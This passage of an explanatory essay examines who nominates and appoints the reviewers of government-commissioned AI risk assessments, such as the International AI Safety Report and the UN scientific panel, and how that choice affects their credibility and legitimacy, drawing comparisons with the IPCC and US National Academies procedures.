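# Who chooses the reviewers of government-commissioned AI risk assessments, and what it does to their credibility

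## What a government-commissioned AI risk assessment is, and who can choose its reviewers

A government-commissioned AI risk assessment is a report, ordered by a government or an intergovernmental body, that brings together the evidence on the dangers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Its writers read what companies, universities and government institutes have published, judge how reliable it is, and tell officials where experts agree, where they disagree and what nobody knows. They usually don't run their own experiments.

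Three such assessments are published or under way in late 2026. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the UK's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. A United Nations scientific panel of forty experts released a preliminary report in July 2026. In October, a White House task force agreed to order a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

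The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, illustrates what such an assessment covers. It starts with what AI systems can do now and might do by 2030. It then sorts the risks into malicious use (such as cyberattacks or help with biological weapons), malfunctions (such as a loss of human control), and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. The last part covers ways to manage these risks. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations.

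A commissioned assessment covers a whole field rather than a single AI model, and its authors normally write for publication. By contrast, under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks companies for access to their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. As of September, the framework for those reviews was confidential and nobody had to publish the results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

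A government might order an assessment to help with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities move fast and evidence about the risks arrives slowly, so a government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. An assessment can't remove that problem, but officials can learn from it which claims already have good evidence behind them. Giving everyone the same text also has some value. The United Nations' *FAQ* on its panel emphasizes that all member states receive the assessments at the same time, whatever their own level of technology. Once an assessment is published, governments also can't plead ignorance. "We can no longer say we did not know," said António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, at the July launch, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's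 'too High' Risks*.

Few of the officials who receive such a report can check its science, so they have to judge it by other signs, including who wrote and reviewed it and who chose those people.

### Who does what

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* and is a good guide to the roles.

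The commissioner orders the report, and in doing so sets its question and often its deadline. The General Assembly confined the UN panel to the non-military domain, so the panel will not cover autonomous weapons, whoever its members are. The American task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chose to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. The Director of National Intelligence leads that task force, and its leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

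The secretariat is the staff who run the process. Under the UK rulebook, they advise the chair on who should write the report, work with governments to form the advisory panel, collate the panel's comments and coordinate the edits. Much of this is clerical, but whoever summarizes thirty sets of comments has some say in which ones the chair notices. For the 2026 edition, the staff came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio.

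The chair runs the work and, under the rulebook, has the final say on its scope, its wording and who joins the writing group. The UN panel has a weaker arrangement. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its members elect two co-chairs from among themselves, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two international assessments are less separate than their rules suggest.

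The chair of the *International AI Safety Report* appoints its authors and a group of senior advisers, who numbered 24 for the 2026 edition. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who comment on drafts, are chosen differently. The 2024 rules gave one seat to a nominee of each country that had attended the Bletchley summit and one to the United Nations.

Outside reviewers comment without sitting on any panel. Bengio and colleagues thank eighteen companies and about thirty civil society organisations, including the Royal Society. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, so the makers of the leading AI systems commented on a report about the risks of such systems. About seventy individuals also read drafts informally.

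Members of the Expert Advisory Panel count as reviewers here, although they vote on nothing. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers had full discretion over the content and took in feedback "where appropriate". A reviewer, as used here, is someone who must be shown the draft and whose objections must be dealt with, even if someone else makes the final decision, as the editor of a scientific journal does. The 2024 rules obliged the chair and secretariat to seek consensus among panel members, show them a near-final version, and offer those who still disagreed a footnote or an appendix for their view. A nominee who can publish a dissent beside the finding has some influence over the text.

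One person can hold more than one role. David Sacks co-chairs the US science council and is also an external participant in the task force that ordered the council's report, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Different roles may also call for different people. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), an early proposal for a global AI commission, recommended that the main decision-making bodies have broad geographic representation and that the working groups consist mainly of scientists.

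### From a name to a seat

Choosing the reviewers usually involves about six separate decisions, and a different body can control each.

Someone has to call for candidates, and whoever drafts the criteria for that call narrows the field a little before selection begins. The UN's call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries.

Nominating someone means putting their name forward, which doesn't by itself give them a seat. The standard example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) describes how the IPCC begins with a broad call, after which governments and organisations nominate experts using standardised materials. For the UN's AI panel, individuals could apply for themselves, and member states could also nominate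 candidates.

The next step is screening, which removes candidates who don't meet the criteria. Guterres, in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, credits this work to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO. Staff from all three now serve in the panel's secretariat. More than 98% of candidates were eliminated between the screening and the Secretary-General's final list of 40, before the General Assembly voted on anyone.

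The vote was the appointment, the decision that gives a person the seat. An appointing body often votes on a slate, a list of names that someone else has drawn up. The Secretary-General put forward forty names for forty seats, which the United Nations (2025) called a "closed list" in a negotiating draft of the founding resolution. A body that votes on a closed list can accept or refuse it but can't replace any of the names. A list with more names than seats leaves more choice. *Political Problems Facing Governments in Using Scientific Advice* (2008) suggests that the leading national research institutions propose names and the government appoint from among them, so that the government chooses within limits that scientists have set. Nomination and appointment can also be a single step. Under the UK rulebook, governments' nominations determine who takes part in the Expert Advisory Panel, without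 a screening step.

Someone must also decide which part of the assessment each appointed expert reviews. An excellent virologist helps little if she gets the chapter on jobs. The UN panel sets up its own working groups, so its members, at least, control this step.

Removal gets the least attention. Members of the UN panel have a fixed three-year term. The UK rulebook provides for a review of the Expert Advisory Panel's membership after each AI summit, but doesn't specify who conducts it. A related US case suggests why this might matter. The director of the US government's AI testing centre lost the job in April 2026 within days of getting it, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). He was not reviewing a commissioned assessment, but an expert whom the commissioner can dismiss at will has a reason for caution that an expert with a fixed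 term lacks.

### Credibility, legitimacy and two kinds of independence

Lack of credibility, lack of legitimacy and lack of independence are different faults in a panel and have different remedies, though people who distrust a panel may use the terms interchangeably.

The usual source for the first two is Cash, Clark and colleagues' *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a 2003 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They argue that scientific advice is more likely to have an effect when its users find it simultaneously credible, legitimate and relevant ("salient" in their terms). *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, a working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), contains fuller definitions.

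Credibility is readers' belief that the findings are technically sound. Most readers can't test this directly, so, as Cash and colleagues point out, they judge by the scientific process, who took part, and whether the organisations involved have been right before. For example, a health official might find a chapter on biological weapons credible because virologists she respects have checked it.

Legitimacy is readers' belief that the process was fair and gave due weight to those affected. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries objected that its assessment included too few scientists and perspectives from their regions. A reader could share that objection and still accept all of the assessment's temperature data.

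Relevance is a separate issue. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s went largely unread by the governments it was meant for because it addressed questions that held little interest for them. Better reviewers might have noticed this problem, but it isn't clear that they would have helped otherwise.

Legitimacy can matter to experts as well as to politicians and the public. *When "Good Evidence" Is Not Enough*, a study of malaria policy at the World Health Organization, found that technically good evidence did not secure universal agreement on two preventive treatments. The technical specialists also cared whether the process for handling that evidence was legitimate.

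These qualities can conflict when someone picks a panel. Cash and colleagues note that excluding non-mainstream experts to protect credibility may reduce legitimacy, while including a wider range of people may make the science look tainted by politics. Their evidence comes from case studies of water management, farm research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, and includes no experiments and nothing on AI. It supports their vocabulary better than it supports any prediction about how a particular AI panel's membership would affect its credibility or legitimacy.

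There is also more than one kind of independence. Formal independence means that the rules guarantee freedom from instruction by states or companies. The UN panel has this on paper: members serve in a personal capacity, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN has no power to review or approve the findings.

Perceived independence is the degree to which readers believe that the reviewers were free of such influence, and it can fall even when the formal guarantees do not change. The US testing centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics worried that findings might change to suit the industry, while others thought that the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money. The UN panel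 also has formal guarantees, but the Trump administration objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen its members, according to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper.

### Four answers and three current cases

People who think about these assessments give four main answers to the question of who should choose.

One approach is for each participating government to nominate its own reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report* fills its Expert Advisory Panel this way.

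Others would have an academy or another body outside the government choose the reviewers. An academy is a self-governing body of elected scientists, such as the US National Academies or the Royal Society. The government still orders the study, but the academy picks the reviewers.

Those who prefer an open call use the UN panel as their model. Anyone may apply, and several bodies share the decision about whom to select.

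Finally, the commissioning government can choose its own advisers without giving any outside body a say. In the US, for example, the president appoints the members of the science council.

The table shows the three current assessments. No academy has the power to appoint in any of them. The last cell for the American report is a guess based on precedent. In April 2024, under President Biden, the council's members discussed an earlier AI report in public for nearly an hour and then voted unanimously for it, according to FedScoop's *Scientists must be empowered — not replaced — by AI*.

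| Assessment | Who commissioned it | Who nominated | Who appointed | Who has the last word on the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 edition | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit | Over 30 countries and international organisations, for the advisory panel | Nominators in effect, for the advisory panel; the chair, for authors and senior advisers | The chair and the writing team |
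| UN scientific panel's reports | UN General Assembly | Applicants themselves, and member states | General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list of forty | The panel |
| US science council's AI risk report | Super Intelligence Force, at the White House | No outside body with a formal role | The US president | Probably the council, on the 2024 precedent |

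## The case for letting governments nominate the reviewers

The case for government nomination starts from the premise that an assessment's findings matter only if governments accept them, or at least stop disputing them. A commissioned assessment can't compel anyone to act, so even a good chapter on cyberattacks makes no difference if ministries ignore it.

The second premise is that a government is more likely to accept a finding if an expert it chose has reviewed it. Suppose a minister reads that AI models can help people make biological weapons. She can't check this herself, and she may suspect that foreign scientists wrote it with foreign interests in mind. If an expert her government picked has read the drafts, argued about the wording and reported back, she can ask that expert how good the evidence is. She would also find it awkward to reject the finding in public when her government's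 nominee had the chance to challenge it and didn't.

If both premises hold, a seat on the review panel is a fairly cheap way to buy a government's acceptance.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that scientific rigour alone doesn't win political acceptance, and that involving policymakers in the drafting is a powerful way to get them to engage with the findings and accept them. They also value the process itself, because the people who work through the evidence together will meet again in other negotiations. The paper grew out of a July 2024 workshop run by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin School.

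This is informed judgement rather than measurement. It is based on experience with climate change and a few other fields, and on a workshop whose participants spoke without attribution. Some of the authors were also close to their subject. Kwan Yee Ng was a writer on the *International AI Safety Report*, and Claire Dennis is listed in the secretariat of its January 2025 edition.

The argument from fairness needs neither premise. A search for the world's leading AI researchers would probably find many people in California and London and very few in Kigali. When each country nominates, Rwanda gets a reviewer on the same terms as France. In Cash and colleagues' terms, this is a gain in legitimacy, even if the Rwandan nominee changes nothing in the assessment.

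### How nomination works in the International AI Safety Report

The UK government announced the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit and chose Bengio as its chair. The 2024 edition states that the UK commissioned him, while later editions attribute the mandate to all the nations at the summit.

On 1 February 2024 the UK government published the rules and the first list of panel members. The panel had 32 members, from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. In the government's announcement, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio promised that the countries behind the summit's declaration would "all have a hand in its writing".

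The rules leave the scope and text of each report to the chair, who should also preside over at least two meetings of the panel during the report's development. In practice, the panel's members seem to have had some early influence. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the interim version of the first edition, Bengio (2024) thanks them for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for commenting later on the full draft. Influence over scope matters because a risk that falls outside it gets no chapter for reviewers to dispute.

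A government's nominee can't block a sentence, but can attach a public objection to it.

Nominees are also expected to promote the report at home after publication. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a list of panel members updated in July 2025, the panel "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Nominees can also bring the views of their country's experts into the review. Ciarán Seoighe, who held the Irish seat and was a deputy head of the country's research funder, described himself as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'* (2025). By his account, Ireland contributed more than one person's opinion to the review, although it had only one member on the panel.

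### Officials and scientists on the panel

The July 2025 list gives job titles, so it is possible to count how many nominees worked for the governments that nominated them.

Thirty countries had a seat, but those of Australia and the Philippines were vacant at the time. Of the nominees from the other 28, 13 held a government post, including Canada's chief science adviser, a deputy head of innovation in a Swiss federal department, and the director general for European Union and foreign relations at the Turkish industry ministry. The total rises to 15, just over half, if it includes Italy's nominee, a legal expert for an undersecretary of state, and Seoighe, who worked for a state agency. The EU, the OECD (a group of mostly wealthy democracies) and the United Nations sent their own staff.

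Of the remaining 13 nominees, five are academics, chosen by Brazil, Chile, China, India and South Korea. (The list gives the Korean nominee the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently by mistake, since an earlier edition places him at Seoul National University.) Germany and Spain chose the heads of research institutes, Japan chose a Sony executive, and Mexico chose the managing director of LobsterTel. The nominees of Indonesia, the Netherlands, Rwanda and Ukraine came from advisory councils and similar bodies, which sit somewhere between government, research and industry.

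The case for nomination is strongest when the nominees are officials, because a director general can put a finding in front of a minister much more easily than a professor can. But a reader who worries about state influence will prefer the professor. The 2024 rules let each government choose between officials and academics. They set no criteria for nominees and don't require them to act independently of the government that sent them, whereas members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity.

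Most nominees have stayed, which helps the argument. Of the 30 country nominees on the panel for the May 2024 interim report, 23 also appear in the 2026 edition. Someone who has followed the evidence for two years can probably explain it at home better than someone who joined for the last draft. The nominees also get public credit. The online record of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists 92 authors, and 32 of them are the nominees of countries and international organisations. A government would look a little foolish if it dismissed the report as the work of outsiders when its own official is a named co-author.

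### What changed between the 2024 rules and the 2026 edition

The 2024 rules covered only the interim and final versions of the first report and called for a review before any later report. As of October 2025, the UK government's page for the rules recorded only one update since publication, to the list of members, so it is hard to know which rules still applied to the 2026 edition. The table compares the 2024 rules with the process that Bengio and colleagues describe in the 2026 edition.

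| | Rules and panel of February 2024 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Who nominates | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |
| What the panel does | Advises the chair on content | Advises the chair on content, with "technical feedback only" |
| What happens to objections | The chair decides; members may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix | The writers and chair consider feedback and use it where appropriate |
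| Outside organisations | No role in the rules | About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies review a consolidated draft |

The phrase "technical feedback only" lets a cautious government send someone to read the drafts without appearing to endorse any policy. But it also weakens the argument for nomination, because a government that has supplied only technical feedback hasn't committed to much.

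The nominees may also have lost the option of publishing a dissent. The interim report of May 2024 had a page headed "Differing views". Neither the January 2025 edition nor the 2026 one lists such a page in its contents, though a dissent could still be in a footnote. Perhaps the nominees had nothing left to object to. But if they can no longer publish a dissent, they have lost their one formal power over the text.

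More companies and civil society groups now review the reports, but how they are chosen remains unclear. The interim report listed five organisations that had provided comments, all based in the UK. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, listed 19 civil society groups and 14 companies. The 2026 list includes OpenAI, which was absent in 2025, but no Chinese AI developers, although Zhipu was on the 2025 list. The acknowledgements in these two editions give no information about who invited the organisations, what criteria were used, or whether any others declined.

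National contacts may have suggested some of the outside reviewers. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) names four Australian organisations that contributed, which is a lot for a country of its size in a list of about fifty. The list also includes two Israeli research centres. National involvement is only a guess from the names, but if it is right, governments influence the choice of outside reviewers as well as filling the panel.

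### How the IPCC combines nomination with selection

The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for its principles, and people who favour government nomination usually cite it as the precedent. The IPCC gives governments much more power than the *International AI Safety Report* does, but at different stages of the process.

Governments and observer organisations, such as universities and scientific societies, nominate authors for IPCC reports. The Bureau, a group of scientists elected by member governments, selects the authors and can also pick people nobody nominated. It aims for a balance of scientific views, regions, men and women, and new and experienced authors.

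Reviewers join through a separate process. Once the authors have a draft, experts can register to comment on it by stating their expertise, without needing a government to nominate them. Governments comment on a later draft. Their delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, with scientists in the room to judge whether proposed wording still fits the evidence. According to Pouget and colleagues, the whole process involves 195 governments and takes five to seven years.

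The IPCC is a weaker precedent for government-nominated reviewers than it first appears, because its expert reviewers nominate themselves. Governments stand by the result mainly because they approve it line by line, and a delegation can't easily disown a sentence it agreed to. The *International AI Safety Report* has national nominees but no such approval. Skipping that step made it much faster, with an interim report about six months after the Bletchley summit, but no government has had to agree to anything in it.

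The IPCC's selection system has had its own critics. In 2010, after errors came to light in an IPCC report, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that the IPCC, by then more than twenty years old, establish formal criteria and a formal process for selecting its lead authors. The advice applies at least as well to the AI panel, which has no selection step.

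American climate scientists could still become IPCC authors after the US federal government stopped taking part in 2025, because their government had never been the only body able to nominate them. A group of American universities, working with the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, nominated US scientists through the route open to observer organisations.

The AI panel has no such second route. When the United States dropped out of the 2026 edition, it also lost its seat. American experts still worked on the report, because the chair had appointed many as writers and senior advisers, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. But nobody could nominate an American to the panel in the government's place. If the point of nomination is a panel that reflects the countries affected, it would make sense to let a national academy or a group of universities fill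 a seat that a government leaves empty.

### One report for governments and another for scientists

Pouget and colleagues don't want governments to control every assessment. They argue that broad participation makes a report slower and less focused, but that a fast report by a few scientists may leave many governments feeling that it has little to do with them. They therefore propose producing both kinds of report.

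The United Nations would run the first, with states deeply involved from the start, much as in the IPCC. It would take several years and could cover the benefits of AI as well as many kinds of risk, because some countries worry more about missing out on the technology than about its dangers. Governments and scientists would create it together, which by the paper's own account would make it slower and less independent.

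The second report would continue the work of the *International AI Safety Report*. It would come out at least once a year and cover only the risks of the most advanced systems. Independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would otherwise have little input. The paper considers three possible hosts: the network of government AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world. Each has weaknesses. The OECD, for example, has a strong record of producing such reports but would struggle to include China as an equal.

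The UN could formally request the scientists' report and use it as evidence, and the request would give the scientists some political standing. The paper warns against tying the scientists too closely to the UN, because a dispute among states could then delay the scientists' work or put pressure on their conclusions.

Pouget and colleagues also look at lighter ways of involving states. In the biodiversity equivalent of the IPCC, governments help set the scope and approve the summary, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. On the UN's committee on atomic radiation, governments supply data and comment on drafts but don't approve them. Pouget and colleagues say this works because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee doesn't address the technology's economic benefits, but neither condition holds for AI.

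This division of labour is attractive, and it answers the objection that governments will slow down or water down anything they touch, which would defeat a simpler argument for nomination. Even if governments do this to one report, they can't do it to the other. But the arrangement requires enough money and experts for two good reports, and the same few hundred people are likely to be asked to work on both.

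The UN instead set up a panel of individual experts whose findings governments have no power to approve. The paper had warned that a purely scientist-led process at the UN might dilute the material on AI risks and still lack the political acceptance that comes from involving states. So neither international assessment now has as much government involvement as the paper said a UN report needed.

### Does a nominee bring a government along?

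The United States is the obvious counterexample. It had a nominee from the start: Saif Khan of the Commerce Department for the first report, and by July 2025 Abby Warren, a deputy general counsel in the same department. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim update to the series, still described a panel of 30 countries. The February 2026 edition has 29, without the United States. Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier versions and declined to sign the final one. Its reasons aren't clear. It may have disliked the content or been retreating from international agreements in general.

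Either way, the US government's nominee took part in the review, and the government still did not accept the assessment. That rules out the simple version of the second premise, that a government will accept an assessment if its nominee has examined it. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, so its acceptance would have mattered more than any other country's.

Defenders of nomination can reply that no way of choosing reviewers would survive every change of president. The Biden administration agreed to the report, and the Trump administration inherited it. They can also point out that 29 countries stayed, including China, whose nominee, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been on the panel throughout.

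This is fair, but the 29 don't prove much either, because governments that send a nominee probably already took the subject seriously. Someone would have to compare them with similar countries that had no seat to find out whether the seat made a difference.

It is also unclear what the 29 have accepted. The Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), described the report as "backed by" the panel. Yet the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone in the advisory groups, or of any government that supported it. Ministers from South Korea, France and India have written warm forewords to successive versions, which is better evidence of acceptance. But each country was hosting the AI summit for which that version was due, so it had another reason to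 be friendly. A government can also welcome a report and take from it mainly what it already wanted. India's minister used his foreword partly to call for fair access to computing power and data.

### Dissent, British control and empty seats

Pouget and colleagues mention one dissent, from Ireland. Its representative on the panel "noted concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative", and the interim report included this objection. The dissent need not mean that nomination failed, because the objection was to tone, and a government can dislike a report's tone while relying on its facts. Ireland also kept its seat, and in January 2025 Seoighe was speaking to the Irish press as the country's expert on the panel. A published objection probably does more for acceptance than a forced compromise would, because the dissenting government doesn't have to pretend to agree and everyone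 else can see how narrow the disagreement is.

A more serious complaint is that the UK alone wrote the procedures. Pouget and colleagues list this among the report's limitations, along with the small number of countries involved, most of them rich. The UK also picked the chair, hosts most of the secretariat and owns the copyright. Countries outside the Bletchley group got no seats in the process.

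The UK had good reason to set the first rules itself, because thirty governments negotiating them from scratch probably couldn't have produced an interim report by May 2024. Bengio has also written that he made sure the UK agreed to give the scientists complete independence. That protects the text from the UK, but it doesn't give anyone else a say in the rules. The obvious remedy is to let the nominating governments approve the procedures for future editions while leaving the text to the chair. This would take some time, but only once, and it wouldn't slow down the writing.

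Some governments also nominate late. Kenya's first nominee held the seat on an interim basis, was replaced by a colleague for the January 2025 edition and was back by July. Australia and the Philippines, which had both taken part in the first report, had empty seats that month. All 29 countries had a nominee by the time the 2026 edition was published, and Australia's was a researcher from its national science agency. But the planning phase, when the chair's team was working out what the report would cover, had run from February to July 2025. The new edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and his colleagues consulted widely before narrowing the scope, but a country without a nominee had one less way to object.

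An empty seat does less harm here than it would under the IPCC's line-by-line approval, because the chair can carry on without the missing comments. The harm falls mostly on the absent country. But a small government with few AI specialists may be delaying because it has nobody to send, and then help finding someone would be more useful to it than a formal right to nominate.

### The charge that governments soften the findings

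Critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions about the effects of climate change to reach political compromises. Pouget and colleagues, who report the accusation, think the danger is greatest where the science is most uncertain, for example when a report assigns likelihoods to future scenarios. Much of an AI risk assessment is similarly uncertain, and governments with AI industries to protect would have an obvious interest in lower risk estimates.

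The accusation concerns a process in which governments approve the text, and a nominee who can only comment has much less leverage. Ireland's case is a small piece of evidence for this. A nominee from a state agency wanted a less negative report and got a note recording his concern. But this is a single case, and successful pressure would leave no dissent on record. If the secretariat published the panel's comments and the writers' responses, as the IPCC does with its own review comments, readers could see which governments' nominees asked for softer wording and how often they got it.

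## The case for appointment by science academies and other outside bodies

Even a government that picks its reviewers fairly has trouble proving it. Suppose a minister has just approved a dozen large data centres and then chooses the experts who will check a report on AI risk. She may well choose the best people in the country, but readers can't easily tell, because a panel chosen to spare her embarrassment could have just as many professors on it.

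People who want academies to choose the reviewers argue that nobody who will have to act on a report, or might be embarrassed by it, should pick the people who check it. This concern about incentives applies even if nobody has behaved badly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute tests AI models and also supplies staff for the *International AI Safety Report*, which evaluates how much such tests are worth. The staff may be scrupulous, but a sceptic would be more comfortable if an outside body had chosen the reviewers of the chapter on such tests.

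An academy is well suited to choosing reviewers because it has a reputation to lose. It runs studies on many subjects for many clients and expects to keep doing so for decades. If it chose reviewers to please one ministry and people found out, readers would trust its other studies less too. A panel set up for a single report has no other studies to put at risk. This risk only deters an academy if people can find out, so it needs rules that let outsiders see whom it has chosen and object.

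### Haas on scientists and states

Scientists can't force a state to do anything. In *Preserving the Epistemic Authority of Science in World Politics* (2018), Peter Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, argues that their influence depends on states deferring to them voluntarily, and that states do so when they regard the scientists as legitimate. He calls advice "usable knowledge" when it is credible, legitimate and salient, the same three qualities that Cash and colleagues describe.

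According to Haas, scientists' credibility comes from their publications, posts and good records, and also from their presumed impartiality, which he measures by their independence from the states that sponsor the work. A state that chooses the scientists itself therefore undermines one of its own reasons for listening to them. Haas lists thirteen criteria of legitimacy that scholars have proposed, including the scientists' independence and a transparent way of selecting them.

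Haas applies this to the IPCC. After the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review, the IPCC changed its management and standardised how its authors describe uncertainty. But Haas objects that states still nominated and appointed the chapter writers, which kept the process subordinate to governments' worries about the domestic costs of climate policy. He slightly overstates the states' control, since the IPCC's Bureau has the final say on authors. But governments elect the Bureau, so a weaker version of his point still holds.

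Haas (2018) is more positive about the same reforms in a shorter essay, *Protecting the Legitimacy of Science in World Politics*, calling them "a successful strategy" against the IPCC's critics, partly because the reformers promoted more openness about how the IPCC chooses its experts. The two judgements are compatible, because a panel can gain trust by explaining how it chooses experts, even while states keep control of the choice. Together they suggest that selection by states is a handicap that a scientific panel can survive.

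Haas acknowledges that there is very limited empirical work on the legitimacy of science at the global level, and that nobody knows how far different audiences share his criteria. He looks mainly at legitimacy in the eyes of states, because states convene and pay for the panels, and he accepts that they may want more political control than scientific independence allows. An academy could therefore choose a more impartial panel that governments like less.

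He also notes that people may overlook an illegitimate process when they believe the institution works, as they do with some central banks. AI assessments are too new to have earned that trust, so for now their readers have more reason to look at the process.

### How a National Academies study works

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the federal government, have one of the most detailed procedures for keeping a sponsor away from the people who write and review a report.

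A study begins with a contract. According to the National Academies (2016), their staff and board members work with the sponsor to settle the "statement of task" (the exact questions the study has to answer), length and cost, which an executive committee of the academies' governing board must then approve. The sponsor has a lot of influence at this stage. A government that wanted to avoid findings about the loss of control over AI could order a study of cyberattacks instead, and the report could be excellent and independent without addressing loss of control. The academies can decline a task they think is badly framed, but they can't make anyone fund a better one.

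The academies then choose the committee that will write the report, using the statement of task to decide what expertise and range of views it needs. The first appointments are provisional. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the public has 20 calendar days to comment on them, and the comment period reopens if members are added later. The academies use the comments to judge whether the committee has the right expertise and whether its members' views are balanced. Someone who thinks a committee on AI has too many critics of the industry, or too many supporters, can say so before it has done much work.

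Candidates also have to disclose their conflicts of interest. The academies must try to exclude anyone with a conflict relevant to the study, but they can keep that person if they consider the conflict unavoidable and disclose it publicly. Owning shares in an AI company counts as a conflict, while having argued for years that people exaggerate AI risk counts as a point of view, which the academies can balance with someone else's. The conflict rule could be hard to apply to frontier AI, because many of the people who know the latest models best work for the companies that built them or did so recently. An academy that excluded all of them might end up with a committee that has no experience inside an AI company, but one that used the exception too often might leave the rule with little effect.

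The committee gathers evidence mostly in open meetings and deliberates in private. The academies publish short summaries of the private meetings.

The academies then send the draft to outside reviewers they have chosen, whose identities the committee doesn't know. The National Academies ask these reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. A reviewer who thinks AI is less dangerous than the committee does should therefore still pass a well-argued chapter. Reviewers also check that the report answers the statement of task without going beyond it.

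The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* bars release of the report to the sponsor or the public until this review is over, and keeps all drafts and review documents confidential even afterwards. Like anyone else, the sponsor can attend the open meetings, read summaries of the closed ones and comment on the provisional members. By contrast, governments' nominees to the *International AI Safety Report* read and comment on its drafts.

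After publication, readers can learn who the reviewers were, but confidentiality keeps them from learning what the reviewers objected to or how the committee answered. The IPCC publishes its review comments, so a suspicious reader can learn more about the arguments behind a sentence in an IPCC report.

### What section 15 requires

Some of this procedure is federal law and some is the academies' own practice. Congress's *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* took the academies' committees out of the general rules for committees that advise the US government and put them under a new section 15, now section 1014 of title 5 of the US Code.

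Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, an agency may not use advice from an academy committee set up under an agreement with that agency if any agency or federal officer had actual management or control of the committee. This is a good way to enforce independence, because an agency that pressures a committee risks paying for a report it can't use.

| Part of the study | What the academies do | What section 15 requires |
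|---|---|---|
| The question | Agree it with the sponsor, then seek approval from their governing board | Nothing specific |
| Control of the committee | Keep the sponsor out of its deliberations | No management or control by an agency or federal officer |
| Choice of members | Name them provisionally and take comments for 20 days | Public notice and an opportunity to comment |
| Conflicts of interest | Ask candidates to disclose them | Efforts to avoid relevant conflicts |
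| Meetings | Gather evidence in the open and deliberate in private | Mostly open evidence-gathering, and public summaries of closed meetings |
| Outside review | Choose anonymous reviewers and keep drafts from the sponsor | Names of the principal outside reviewers after publication |
| Final report | Publish it | Publication, in abbreviated form if the full text would disclose protected matters |

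The academies themselves made the rules that keep the draft from the sponsor and the reviewers' names from the committee, so they could drop those rules without breaking the law. A government elsewhere that wanted the same protection from its own academy would have to write it into law, or at least into the contract.

The provision for an abbreviated report could matter a good deal for AI. It protects information that US freedom of information law exempts from disclosure, such as classified information and trade secrets. A similar exemption covers material that outsiders present to a committee. Pouget and colleagues list reliance on published sources as a limitation of the first *International AI Safety Report*, because so much of the best evidence on frontier AI belongs to companies. An academy committee could examine some of that evidence in confidence, although it has no power to demand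 it.

### An academy study of AI and biological threats

The academies have already used this procedure for one AI risk. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Secretary of Defense to contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI could increase biological threats and help reduce them. The academies appointed a committee with expertise in biology, AI and biosecurity, and published its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, in March 2025.

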